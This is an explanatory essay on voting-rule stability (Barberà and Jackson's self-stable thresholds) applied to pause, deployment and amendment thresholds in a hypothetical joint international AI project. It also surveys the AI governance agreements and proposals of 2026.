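# Self-stable voting rules and the renegotiation of AI pause and deployment thresholds after capability shifts

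## Pause, deployment and amendment thresholds in a joint AI project

In a joint international AI project, several governments would build advanced AI models together and vote on what to do with them. They would regularly have to decide whether to deploy a model, which means releasing it or putting it to use, and whether to pause, which means halting a training run or withdrawing a model already in use. Some people who have thought about such projects want deployment to require many votes and a pause to require few.

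The members would set these voting thresholds at the start, before anyone knows who will lead in AI a few years later. Some members would later pull ahead and might regret what they had signed. The original thresholds would then last only if the members who wanted to change them lacked the votes to do so. A voting rule is self-stable if the body that uses it would not vote, under its own amendment procedure, to replace it. Any such project would have to face the question of whether a high threshold for deployment and a low one for pausing can be self-stable, and can remain so as the members' relative strength in AI changes.

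### Thresholds and the status quo

A threshold is the number or share of votes that a proposal needs to pass. If the proposal falls short, the status quo stays in force. A failed vote on deployment therefore leaves the model unreleased, while a failed vote on a pause lets a training run continue or a model stay in use. As a result, a threshold of eight votes out of ten is cautious when it applies to releases but permissive when it applies to pauses.

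Every threshold also sets the size of the blocking minority, the smallest group whose opposition defeats a proposal. With *n* members, one vote each and a threshold of *k*, that size is *n* − *k* + 1. If eight of ten members must agree, three can block. An abstention has the same effect as a no, because only yes votes count towards the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore shifts power from small groups that want to pass a proposal to small groups that want to block it.

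In a weighted vote, members hold different numbers of votes, for example in proportion to what they have invested. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a draft design by the research organisation Forethought, would give the United States 52% of the votes in a project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people). When votes are weighted, a blocking minority is a share of the votes rather than a number of members, so a single member with more than a third of the votes can defeat a proposal that needs two-thirds.

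The amendment threshold is the number or share of votes needed to change the deployment threshold, the pause threshold or the distribution of votes. In an amendment vote, the status quo is the existing set of rules, whether good or bad.

The case for making deployment harder than pausing rests mostly on reversibility. A mistaken pause wastes time and forgoes benefits, but a mistaken release may be impossible to undo. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) regard AI that escapes human control as harder to reverse than misuse or economic upheaval. Forethought adds that once AI begins to speed up its own development, a project could gain a great deal from being able to stop, even if only for some months. Delay also has drawbacks, and Forethought counts falling behind competitors among the risks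 of a bureaucratic joint project.

### Ten members, eight votes to deploy, three to pause

Suppose a project has ten members with one vote each. Deployment needs eight votes (D = 8) and a pause needs three (P = 3). The amendment threshold, A, can be anywhere from six (a bare majority) to ten (unanimity).

| Decision | Yes votes to pass | What happens if the vote fails | Members who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
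| Deploy a model | D = 8 | The model stays unreleased | 3 |
| Halt training or withdraw a model | P = 3 | Training or use continues | 8 |
| Change D, P or the distribution of votes | A | The old rules stay in force | 11 − A |

The deployment threshold D requires eight votes to release a model, and the low pause threshold P means that the model needs the continuing consent of eight members to stay in use. Suppose that eight members favour a release and two oppose it. The model is released, and the two opponents are one vote short of a pause. If an accident later changes one supporter's mind, the three critics can withdraw the model. Bringing it back counts as a new deployment, so it takes eight votes again. The example also requires eight votes to restart a halted training run.

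The two thresholds match exactly when D + P = *n* + 1, which here is eleven. With P = 2, the two losers of an 8–2 vote could then withdraw the model, so a lasting release would need nine supporters. With P = 4, three opponents could prevent a release but not reverse one, so whether a model with seven supporters was in use would depend only on whether it had already been released.

Members can also vote to change the thresholds, so none of this settles how long they last. Suppose that A = 6, and that six members want to release a model which the other four oppose. Six votes are too few to deploy it, but they are enough to lower D to six, and the same six members can then approve the release. They would also have to raise P to at least five, which they have the votes to do, because otherwise the four opponents would order a withdrawal at once. If A = 8, the six members can't pass either amendment,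 so they can't deploy the model.

Any three members can call a pause, whatever the value of A, but they cannot always protect the rule that lets them do so. Blocking an amendment takes 11 − A members, which is five if A is six, three if A is eight, and one if A is ten. If A is below eight, a cautious minority of three cannot on its own block an amendment that removes its power to pause a model.

The same arithmetic also protects bad rules. At A = 10, a single member can keep D and P where they are even if the other nine have good reason to think the founders chose badly, whether by being too cautious or too hasty.

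### What a capability shift changes

A capability shift occurs when the lead in AI changes hands, or changes in size, after the members have agreed on the rules. Leads can be short. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated the American lead at around six months, based on how long a Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused alone. Such shifts could still happen in a joint project even if its members gave up frontier training at home, because chip factories, data centres and engineers would still be in particular countries.

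A shift can have three effects, and it helps to keep them apart.

A capability shift can change what members want. A member that voted against early release while it trailed may vote for early release when its own companies stand to earn the most from it.

A capability shift can change how many votes members hold. If votes are proportional to investment and deployment needs 80% of them, a member whose share grows from 10% to 25% can then block any deployment alone.

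A capability shift can also change how well members would do outside the project. A member that once depended on its partners' chips may acquire enough of its own to train a comparable model alone, and it then has less to lose from being outvoted.

These effects can occur separately. In the ten-member example, a capability shift does not change the number of votes, because each member has one vote however strong it is, and only an amendment could change that. But the same shift might turn several members from opponents of a release into supporters, or give one of them a credible threat to leave. That threat matters even when an amendment could not pass on its merits, because the others may concede a new threshold to keep the member in.

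It is also unclear which way preferences would move after a capability shift. The leader might want faster deployment, but a comfortable lead also gives it more room to pause, which is one reason Forethought gives for wanting the project to be well ahead of its rivals. A laggard may favour restraint simply because it holds everyone level. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which introduces a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, China accepts joint regulation with the United States partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. If China drew level, it would lose that reason for accepting regulation, even if its view of the dangers stayed the same.

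A member that falls behind also has less to gain from leaving, so it may accept terms it would once have refused. A capability shift can therefore make one member harder to keep in the project and another easier to keep.

### International agreements as of December 2026

In early December 2026, no joint international project was yet building frontier models, the most capable of their time. The closest is a European laboratory that has not opened, so its members have no jointly built model to release or withdraw. The French presidency announced its launch on 2 December in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the European Future AI Lab will work on frontier models as a public-private venture, with more than €1 billion in initial funding, and should begin operations in the second quarter of 2027.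 Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that seven countries are taking part and describes a non-profit laboratory with €800 million in private commitments over five years, alongside public computing time.

Governments and companies also signed several general, voluntary texts on AI safety in the autumn of 2026. The Paris Call of 9 November, which appears in full as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), comes closest to addressing pauses. Nine heads of state or government signed it, among them those of France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, together with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The text contains no voting threshold. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", during training and internal use as well as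 afterwards. Each company therefore decides when to shut down its own models, and the other seventeen signers get no vote. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the document lacks teeth. The complaint is fair on the narrower matter of who may order a pause, because the signers created no body that could order one.

Seven weeks earlier, on 21 September, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission had put their names to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They urged members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, such as skill at hacking, and has nothing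 to do with counting votes. It would determine when the states meet. How many of them would have to agree on a halt once they had met, the leaders did not specify. (In the draft by Scher and colleagues the word has yet another meaning: a threshold there is an amount of training computation above which a run requires approval or may not take place.)

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a domestic agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September with executives of six American companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Each layer applies to a single company. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly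 to work out standards, but Mascellino reports no voting threshold for those meetings or for anything else in the accord. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

Research on pause and deployment thresholds in a joint project must therefore draw on proposed designs, voting theory, and older organisations whose members reopened their voting rules. The main designs are the Forethought draft of January 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement by Scher and colleagues of November 2025, and the AI Futures Project's Plan A of July 2026. No government has adopted any of them. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought describes its proposal as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications, and says it does not currently plan to pursue this line of research further.

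## Which voting rules would survive a vote held under themselves

A group that votes on its voting rule needs a rule for that vote, and then a rule for choosing that one. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1962 but turned to discussing full consent without solving it. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) starts from a rule already in force and examines whether the people who use it would vote to replace it. This tests only whether a rule lasts, so a poor rule can pass.

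### Why each member has a preferred threshold

The model has *n* voters, each with one vote, who will choose between the status quo and a change. A voting rule is a whole number *s* between 1 and *n*, and the change passes if at least *s* voters favour it. When the change is the release of an AI model, *s* is the deployment threshold D.

The voters settle the rule before they know their views on the change. Each voter *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of favouring it when the time comes, and all of them know these probabilities. Their eventual views are independent of one another. A voter scores 1 if the vote goes its way and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected utility under a threshold of *s* is simply its chance of getting its way:

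*Uᵢ*(*s*) = *pᵢ* × Pr(at least *s* − 1 of the others favour the change) + (1 − *pᵢ*) × Pr(at most *s* − 1 of the others favour the change)

A voter that favours the change gets the outcome it wants if at least *s* − 1 others also favour it, while a voter that opposes the change does so if at most *s* − 1 others favour it.

If the group raises its threshold from *k* to *k* + 1, the outcome differs only when exactly *k* voters favour a proposed change, which then fails instead of passing. A voter therefore gains from the higher threshold if it would probably oppose the change in such a case, rather than be one of the *k* supporters.

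The more supporters a change has, the more likely any given voter is to be among them. As the number of supporters, *k*, grows, a voter that starts out as a probable opponent eventually becomes a probable supporter and stays one. Its preferred threshold is the smallest *k* at which it is at least as likely to be a supporter as an opponent. Each step away from that number, in either direction, adds cases that the voter expects to lose. Economists call preferences of this shape single-peaked, and W. W. Badger proved in 1972 that every voter in this model has them. A voter with a higher *p* never prefers a higher threshold than a voter with a lower *p*.

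Barberà and Jackson give an example with ten voters. Four are cautious, each with a 1% chance of favouring the change, and six are eager, each with a 99% chance.

If exactly three voters favour a change, they are almost certainly all eager voters, and about half of the eager voters don't favour it. Each eager voter's chance of being among the three is just under one half, because there is a small chance that one of the three is cautious. Eager voters would therefore rather see such a change fail, even though they favour nearly every proposal. With four supporters the chance rises to about two-thirds, so eager voters prefer a threshold of 4.

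The same reasoning leads a cautious voter to 8. Seven supporters would almost certainly be the six eager voters and one cautious one, so each cautious voter would have about a one-in-four chance of being among them. With eight supporters, the chance is just over one half.

### Self-stable thresholds

A threshold *s* is self-stable if, for every other threshold, fewer than *s* voters would strictly prefer it to *s*. This definition assumes that the group uses the same rule for ordinary business and for changing the rule. Under a clause in the draft European constitution of the early 2000s, for example, the European Council could move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority voting only by a unanimous decision.

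In the simplest case, all members of the group have the same *p*. By Barberà and Jackson's Theorem 1, simple majority is then the only self-stable rule if *n* is odd. If *n* is even, a threshold of exactly half the votes is also self-stable, so the self-stable thresholds for ten such members are 5 and 6.

The value of *p* makes no difference to this result, so ten members that each favour only one release in a hundred still do not want a very high threshold. If *k* of the ten favour a release, each member has a *k*-in-ten chance of being one of them. Each member is therefore more likely to be on the larger side and wants that side to win. A voter's preferred threshold depends on how its *p* compares with everyone else's. As Barberà and Jackson observed in a 2002 draft, a voter that rarely favours change should still want change to be easy if the others favour it even more rarely.

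*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) cites Theorem 1 as if simple majority were the only stable rule whenever a group amends its rule by that same rule. The theorem needs identical voters, and the group of four cautious and six eager voters is a counterexample. Its self-stable thresholds are 7 and 8, as one can check by going through the possibilities:

- At 9 or 10, all ten voters would rather have 8.
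- At 8, the six eager voters want a lower threshold, but they are two votes short.
- At 7, the six eager voters want to go down and the four cautious ones want to go up, and neither group has seven votes.
- At 5 or 6, the six eager voters have enough votes to bring the threshold down to 4.
- At 4, the four cautious voters have enough votes to raise it.
- Below 4, all ten voters want to raise it.

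The members have a lot at stake in whether the threshold is 6 or 7. At 6, the eager voters can usually pass a change by themselves, and each of them gets its way about 95% of the time. At 7, they need at least one cautious voter, and the figure drops to about 5%. A cautious voter's chance of getting its way rises from about 7% at 6 to about 97% at 7.

Some groups have no self-stable threshold. In Barberà and Jackson's example, three of the five voters have *p* = 1/2, one has *p* = 3/8 and one has *p* = 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of 2, the fourth prefers 3 and the fifth prefers 4. At a threshold of 4, the first four voters lower it to 3, and then the first three lower it to 2. At 2, two votes are enough for an amendment, so the fourth and fifth voters raise it to 3 again. All five want to leave thresholds of 1 and 5. The group could alternate between 2 and 3 for as long as its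 members kept voting on the rule.

Barberà and Jackson also show that this can't happen to a group with only two types of voter, such as cautious and eager. For groups with more types, they show that if a group has no self-stable threshold, its mirror image, in which each *p* becomes 1 − *p*, has one. In that sense the problem affects fewer than half of all possible groups. A group can also avoid it by ruling out thresholds below a majority in advance. If each member then picks a preferred threshold from those that remain, the median of their choices is always self-stable.

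Thresholds below a majority carry a separate risk. If a group of ten splits evenly and five votes are enough for any change, one half can pass a measure and the other half can repeal it, over and over. Barberà and Jackson accept that this risk disappears when a decision is irreversible or the rules prevent a quick reversal. The rules of the ten-member project with D = 8 and P = 3 prevent a quick reversal, because three votes cannot bring back a withdrawn model.

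### An 8-of-10 rule through a capability shift

The same arithmetic can describe a project whose members come to disagree. Suppose ten members start with the same probability of favouring a release. Six then take the lead in AI and favour almost every release (*p* = .99), while the other four favour almost none (*p* = .01). Later, some of the cautious members catch up and become eager too. Only the members' preferences change, and each member still has one vote.

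| Members | Threshold the cautious prefer | Threshold the eager prefer | Self-stable thresholds | Is 8 self-stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 | 5, 6 | No |
| Four cautious, six eager | 8 | 4 | 7, 8 | Yes |
| Three cautious, seven eager | 9 | 4 | 4, 8, 9 | Yes |
| Two cautious, eight eager | 9 | 5 | 5, 9 | No |

A threshold of eight out of ten is thus unstable at the start, stable when six members have pulled ahead, and unstable again when eight have. At the start, all ten members prefer a threshold of 5 or 6, so they can agree unanimously to abandon 8. At the end, the two cautious members would like to raise the threshold to 9, but the eight eager members have the eight votes needed to lower it to 5. If members turn from cautious to eager one at a time, 8 becomes self-stable when the fifth member changes and stops being self-stable when the eighth does.

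In this model, a high deployment threshold lasts only while members disagree about releases. There must be enough eager members that the cautious ones want protection, but too few to repeal the threshold. It does not survive a capability shift that makes all members equally keen on releases or equally reluctant.

These results don't require such extreme probabilities. If cautious members favour 30% of releases and eager ones 70%, the self-stable thresholds are still 7 and 8 for the four-and-six split, and 5 and 9 for the two-and-eight split. The results depend much more on the assumption that members mind an unwanted release exactly as much as an unwanted delay. A founder that minds an unwanted release more would want a higher threshold from the start.

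### A separate amendment threshold

Most organisations don't let an ordinary vote change the voting rule. Barberà and Jackson therefore define a constitution as a pair (*s*, *S*), in which *s* is the threshold for ordinary decisions and *S* is the threshold for changing *s*. In a joint AI project, *s* would be the deployment threshold D and *S* the amendment threshold A. A constitution is self-stable if no other value of *s* would get *S* or more votes against the current one. In the United States Senate, ending a debate takes 60 of the 100 votes and changing the rules takes 67, so Barberà and Jackson suggest that one might describe the Senate as (60, 67).

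If a group can set a separate threshold for amendments, it always has at least one self-stable constitution. Simple majority for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for amendments, is self-stable whatever the members' probabilities are. However the members divide, simple majority gives the larger side the outcome it wants, so no other threshold can give the members a higher total expected utility. A threshold that every member strictly preferred would have a higher total, so no such threshold exists, and at least one member will always veto the amendment.

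The other constitution that always works sets *s* at the median of the members' preferred thresholds and *S* at a majority or more. Neither raising nor lowering *s* then has the support of half the members. This is difficult for a project that expects capability shifts, because the median moves. It is 4 with six eager members and 5 with eight. By contrast, the founders can write down majority with unanimity without knowing who will later be eager.

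Neither guarantee covers a deployment threshold of 8 combined with a fixed amendment rule. Barberà and Jackson show that for nearly every pair the guarantees don't cover, some group would vote to change it. A group of ten identical members would change any pair with D = 8, because all ten prefer a lower threshold and so would pass the change even if the amendment rule required unanimity.

A strict amendment rule does help when members are divided. If four members are cautious and six are eager, the six would vote to lower D from 8, so D = 8 survives only if an amendment needs at least seven votes. This minimum rises to eight votes if seven members are eager, and to nine if eight are. Founders who chose A = 7 because it was enough for the first shift would lose their deployment threshold as soon as one more member became eager. With A = 9, the deployment threshold would last until a ninth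 member became eager.

The common combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two-thirds for amendments can also fail. Barberà and Jackson give an example with sixteen voters, five with *p* = .01 and eleven with *p* = .99. A simple majority is nine votes, and a two-thirds majority is eleven. The eleven voters with *p* = .99 prefer a threshold of six for ordinary decisions, and they have just enough votes to replace nine with six. Majority rule would survive if amendments required twelve votes.

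Theorem 5 gives a general condition for majority rule to be safe in a group with an even number of voters. It uses each voter's odds of favouring change, *zᵢ* = *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*), and compares them with a weighted average of the other voters' odds. The weights themselves depend on those odds and add up to one. The constitution that combines simple majority with an amendment threshold of *S* is self-stable if

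*S* > (number of voters whose *zᵢ* is at least the weighted average of the others' odds) > *n* − *S*

With sixteen voters and *S* = 11, between six and ten voters must have odds at or above that average. In the example eleven do, so the condition fails by one voter. Roughly, majority rule with a two-thirds amendment rule is self-stable if neither the relatively eager nor the relatively cautious voters make up two-thirds of the group. The condition is sufficient and almost necessary, but majority rule can be self-stable without meeting it when there are exact ties. In a group of identical voters, for example, everyone's odds equal the average, so the condition fails, but majority rule is still self-stable.

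### California's two-thirds rule

Until 2000, school bonds in California and the taxes to pay for them needed two-thirds of the votes cast, but a ballot proposition could change that rule with a simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55%. It passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have been enough to approve a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

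Barberà and Jackson call a two-thirds rule that half the voters can amend "inherently unstable". This is too strong by their own results, because the rule would have been self-stable, even with a bare majority for amendments, if the median voter had preferred two-thirds. They also don't estimate how likely different Californians were to favour a school bond, so Proposition 39 illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. It shows that a supermajority rule offers little protection once most voters want to remove it and an easier procedure is available.

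An amendment threshold below the ordinary one also creates a problem of timing. In the model, members vote on the rule while still unsure how they will feel about particular proposals. Barberà and Jackson argue that a later vote on the rule, when everyone's views are known, would make no difference if the rule also governs its own amendment. If a proposal's supporters have *s* votes, they can pass it without changing the rule, and if they don't, they can't change the rule either. The argument works for thresholds above one half. It fails if the amendment threshold is lower than the ordinary one, as it was in California and is in the ten-member project when D = 8 and A = 6, because supporters who lack the votes to pass a proposal may still have enough to change the rule first.

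The argument also fails for thresholds below one half, although Barberà and Jackson do not say so. If three votes out of ten are enough to pass a proposal or change the voting rule, seven opponents who expect the proposal can raise the threshold first.

### Rules that must choose themselves

Related research reaches much bleaker conclusions. In Koray (2000), *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, voters know all the options and rank voting rules by the outcomes they would produce. A rule is self-selective if it picks itself when the group uses it to choose among rules. Among rules that treat all options alike and choose any option that every voter ranks first, only dictatorships select themselves against every set of rivals and for every pattern of preferences. A dictator has no reason to pick another rule, because the existing one always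 delivers the dictator's favourite.

Koray's test makes a rule compete with many rivals at once, but real votes on voting rules are usually between two. In the United Kingdom in 2011, for example, 67.9% of voters chose to keep first-past-the-post instead of adopting the instant run-off. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera and Kerman, 2025) requires a rule to beat each rival only in a head-to-head vote, and proves that dictatorships are still the only rules that meet this weaker requirement.

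Their example with five voters and four options shows how a group can use an ordinary voting rule to vote that rule out. Three voters rank the options x, y, z, w, and the other two rank them y, z, w, x. Plurality rule, which counts only first places, chooses x. The Borda count, which gives four points for a first place, three for a second and so on, chooses y by 17 points to 14. The first three voters prefer x to y, so they favor plurality rule, while the other two favor the Borda count. With only two candidates, both rules pick the one with more supporters, so a group that uses the Borda count would vote three to two to replace it with plurality rule. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman give another set of rankings for which plurality rule loses to the Borda count in the same way.

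They also found an exception, which applies when voters' preferences always produce an option that would beat each of the others in a majority vote. The rule that chooses this option is then self-selective, and it is the only self-selective rule that treats voters equally and meets Koray's two conditions.

Using chance is another way for a rule to survive, though hardly an attractive one. *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) considers rules that treat voters and options equally, never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other option, and never make an option less likely to win because voters have come to like it more. The only such rule that would survive a vote held under itself is to draw a voter at random and adopt that voter's favourite. Hermida-Rivera concludes that a society that doesn't want to make decisions this way must use a different rule when it votes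 on changing its usual one. Barberà and Jackson gave the same advice, based on a different argument.

These impossibility results are compatible with the stable thresholds in Barberà and Jackson's model because the two approaches set different requirements. A self-stable threshold only has to avoid defeat, since the status quo stays in place unless a challenger gets enough votes, whereas a self-selective rule has to win outright. Barberà and Jackson's voters also choose between two options and are still uncertain about them, while Koray's may have three or more options and know exactly what each rule would give them.

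Which description better fits a joint AI project depends on when members reopen the rules. If they review the thresholds at fixed intervals, with no release pending, they are close to Barberà and Jackson's voters. If they argue about the rules while deciding whether to release a model widely, offer it to a few users or hold it back, they are closer to Koray's voters, and every rule change is then a way to get a particular result.

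### How far the model reaches

Barberà and Jackson's model is purely theoretical. They suggest testing it on votes in the United States Senate but do not do so themselves. If the model is right, senators who support most bills will oppose any attempt to raise the threshold for ending a debate from 60 votes to two-thirds.

For AI decisions, the most doubtful assumption is that members' views are independent. A serious accident or an alarming test result would probably turn many governments against a release at once. The proof that preferences have a single peak relies on independence to ensure that a voter's chance of being among the supporters rises steadily with their number. Barberà and Jackson note that some forms of correlation preserve this pattern and others destroy it. Without this pattern, a member might prefer both a low and a high threshold to one in between, and counting the members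 on either side of a threshold would no longer show whether it would survive a vote held under itself.

The model also covers only votes between two options at a time and takes the agenda as given. In a real project, whoever drafts the proposals could offer a limited release that divides the cautious members, or could keep an amendment off the agenda. In the model, each voter has one vote, although later authors have extended the analysis to weighted votes.

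Finally, the model assumes that membership is fixed. A member that loses the vote on the threshold stays and accepts the result, and no member can win a better threshold by threatening to leave. With two cautious and eight eager members, a threshold of 9 is self-stable in the model because the eight are one vote short of changing it. The model omits the possibility that those eight, who together hold the lead in AI, leave and start their own project.

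## Whether a high bar to deploy and a low bar to pause can last

The self-stability model covers one threshold at a time, but a joint AI project would have two, D for deployment and P for pausing. The model also assumes that members consider an unwanted release no worse than an unwanted delay. Under that assumption, ten identical members would all vote to abandon D = 8. A high D and a low P can last only if the two thresholds are compatible and enough members consider a bad release worse than a needless halt.

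### When two thresholds contradict each other

Suppose that *k* of the *n* members want a model in use and the other *n* − *k* want it stopped. A release passes if *k* is at least D. A pause passes if *n* − *k* is at least P, which means that *k* is at most *n* − P. If *k* lies anywhere from D to *n* − P, both votes succeed without anyone changing sides. Some value of *k* does this whenever D + P is *n* or less, so the founders need

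D + P > *n*

Any group big enough to release a model and any group big enough to halt it then share at least D + P − *n* members, who would have to vote for both the release and the halt. A project of ten with D = 7 and P = 3 fails the condition. Seven members could release a model, the other three could withdraw it, and the seven could release it again the next day.

Barberà and Jackson describe the cycle that arises with a single threshold below a majority. A single threshold means that D and P are equal, so the condition becomes 2D > *n*. No cycle can arise when a decision can't be reversed. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) can't be reversed, because other people will have copies, so only D can protect the members from such a release.

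The smallest P that meets the condition is *n* − D + 1, which is also the smallest number of members who can block a release. The project with D = 8 and P = 3 is an example. Setting P this low lets a group of that size use its veto after the release as well as before, but doesn't give a veto to any smaller group.

The weakness of an exact fit is that one wavering member can switch a model on and off, as when seven members firmly support it, two firmly oppose it and the tenth keeps changing its mind. Setting P at 4 would prevent this, but three critics could then no longer withdraw a model.

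### Why members would want asymmetric thresholds

In the main model, a voter gains 1 whenever the vote goes its way. Barberà and Jackson relax this in their closing remarks. A voter that opposes a change still gains 1 when it fails, but a voter that favours the change gains some other amount, *x*, when it passes. For an AI project, it is easier to use the harm ratio, *r* = 1/*x*, which is how many times worse a member rates an unwanted go-ahead than an unwanted halt.

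Barberà and Jackson don't work out which thresholds follow, but this takes only a few lines if all members have the same probability *p* of favouring a release. Suppose that exactly *k* of the *n* members turn out to favour one. Each member then has a *k*/*n* chance of being a supporter. Holding the model back costs a supporter 1, and releasing it costs an opponent *r*. A member that doesn't yet know which side it will be on wants the release to go ahead if

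*k*/*n* > *r* × (1 − *k*/*n*), which rearranges to *k* > *nr*/(1 + *r*)

For a pause, let *m* be the number of members that want a halt. Each member has an *m*/*n* chance of being one of them, and it wants the pause to pass if

*r* × *m*/*n* > 1 − *m*/*n*, which rearranges to *m* > *n*/(1 + *r*)

With *n* = 10 and *r* = 3, the cut-offs are 7.5 supporters for a release and 2.5 for a pause. Every member therefore wants D = 8 and P = 3, whatever the value of *p*, so they would keep D = 8 under any amendment rule. If *r* were 1, all ten would abandon D = 8.

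The two cut-offs always add up to *n*. Unless they are whole numbers, rounding each up gives D + P = *n* + 1, so members that use one value of *r* for both decisions get an exact fit without planning for it.

| Harm ratio *r* (ten members) | Preferred D | Preferred P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.5 to 7/3 | 7 | 4 |
| 7/3 to 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 to 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Above 9 | 10 | 1 |

The harm ratio *r* can be as low as 3 even for a member who fears a catastrophe, because it is an average over all the releases that the member would oppose, and most of those might do limited damage. Suppose that 49 unwanted releases in 50 are no worse than an unwanted halt, and that the fiftieth is 100 times worse. The average is then 149/50, or just under 3. If the member raises its estimate for the rare accident to 200 times worse, *r* rises to about 5 and the member wants D = 9 and P = 2. If it lowers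 the estimate to 50 times worse, *r* falls to about 2 and it wants D = 7 and P = 4. A high deployment threshold thus depends on guesses about rare events, and members could easily revise those guesses by a factor of two.

The harm ratio also varies with the kind of decision. Barberà and Jackson note that a society may want different voting rules for different issues, as California did for school bonds. By the same logic, a project might want a higher D for publishing a model's weights than for letting its own engineers use the model.

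The ratio could also differ between releases and withdrawals, so founders who choose each threshold sensibly on its own can still end up with a pair that doesn't work. If hospitals and companies already depend on a model, an unwanted withdrawal does more harm, which lowers *r* for the pause vote. With *r* = 3 for releases and *r* = 2 for withdrawals, members want D = 8 and P = 4, which are compatible. But if members worry more about models already in use, and have *r* = 5 for withdrawals, they want P = 2. With D still at 8, D + P is only 10, and two members could keep withdrawing a model that the other eight kept releasing.

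### A capability shift that changes the stakes

Suppose all ten members start with *r* = 3, D = 8 and P = 3. A capability shift then changes some members' harm ratios, while *p* stays the same for everyone and each member still has one vote.

The choice between D = 8 and D = 7 matters only when exactly seven members favour a release. Each member then has a seven-in-ten chance of being a supporter, and it wants the release to pass if 7 > 3*r*, that is, if *r* < 7/3. The choice between D = 8 and D = 9 matters only when exactly eight members favour a release, and a member wants that release to fail if 2*r* > 8, that is, if *r* > 4. The same cut-offs apply to the pause threshold. When exactly three members want a halt, a member wants the pause to fail if *r* < 7/3, and when exactly two do, it wants the pause to pass if *r* > 4.

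Every member with *r* below 7/3 therefore votes for an amendment that loosens both thresholds to D = 7 and P = 4. A larger change can't win more votes, because any member that prefers D = 6 to D = 8 also prefers D = 7 to D = 8. The members loosen both thresholds once at least A of them have *r* below 7/3, and they tighten both once at least A have *r* above 4.

To change the thresholds safely, the members would need to raise one before lowering the other, or change both in a single vote. If they lower D to 7 before raising P, D + P drops to 10 and three members can keep withdrawing whatever the other seven release. Tightening has the same problem if they lower P to 2 before raising D.

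Running a few shifts for amendment thresholds of six, eight and ten gives these values of D and P:

| Change from *r* = 3 | A = 6 | A = 8 | A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member falls to 2 | 8 and 3 | 8 and 3 | 8 and 3 |
| Six members fall to 2 | 7 and 4 | 8 and 3 | 8 and 3 |
| Nine members fall to 2 | 7 and 4 | 7 and 4 | 8 and 3 |
| One member falls to 2, nine rise to 5 | 9 and 2 | 9 and 2 | 8 and 3 |
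| All ten rise to 5 | 9 and 2 | 9 and 2 | 9 and 2 |

A leader with one vote can't loosen the thresholds by changing its mind unless enough other members have already moved the same way. Up to five members can lose their caution without the thresholds changing if A = 6, seven if A = 8, and nine if A = 10.

The result in the fourth row may be more surprising: when one member pulls ahead and becomes less cautious, its nine partners worry more about what it wants to release, and the project adopts stricter thresholds. The leader could prevent this only if the change required a unanimous vote. So when members have equal votes, the effect of a capability shift depends much more on the members that fall behind than on the one that gets ahead.

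In a project with more members, each threshold suits a narrower range of opinion. With 100 members, D = 76 suits a member only if *r* is between 3 and about 3.17, whereas with ten members, D = 8 suits anyone whose *r* is between 7/3 and 4. Small changes of opinion could therefore lead to more frequent amendments, but each could move the threshold by as little as one vote in a hundred.

These cut-offs work because members with equal *p* line up from the least worried to the most worried. Barberà and Jackson show that members still line up if those more likely to favour a change also care relatively more about getting it. This would cover a leader that becomes both keener on releases and less worried about them, but not one that favours most releases and fears the bad ones more than anyone else does. In that case members may no longer line up, so the positions of the most and least eager members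 would not reveal how those in between would vote. Barberà and Jackson also warn that with unequal stakes, even a group with only two types of voter may have no self-stable threshold. A separate amendment threshold of more than half the votes would still help such a group, because each voter's preferences still have a single peak.

### Whether a lead makes a member less cautious

A capability lead could lower or raise *r*, though people who worry about capability shifts often assume that it lowers it. A leader has more to earn from an early release, so it loses more from a halt. It may also trust its own safety work and expect less harm from a model that its engineers helped to build. But a leader may lose little from a halt that also stops everyone else, and it may discover dangers that the others have not met yet. A laggard may see any halt as a lost chance to catch up.

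In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give a more general reason to expect leaders to change. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is the "power shift problem", in which a penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial compared with what a dominant state could gain. Another is the "type shift problem", in which a government's aims change because new officials take over or the same officials want more as dominance becomes achievable. If they are right, a government's caution when it joins a project is weak evidence of how it would vote once ahead. But their argument is theoretical, and it also gives a leader a reason for restraint, since frightened rivals might attack before it could use its advantage.

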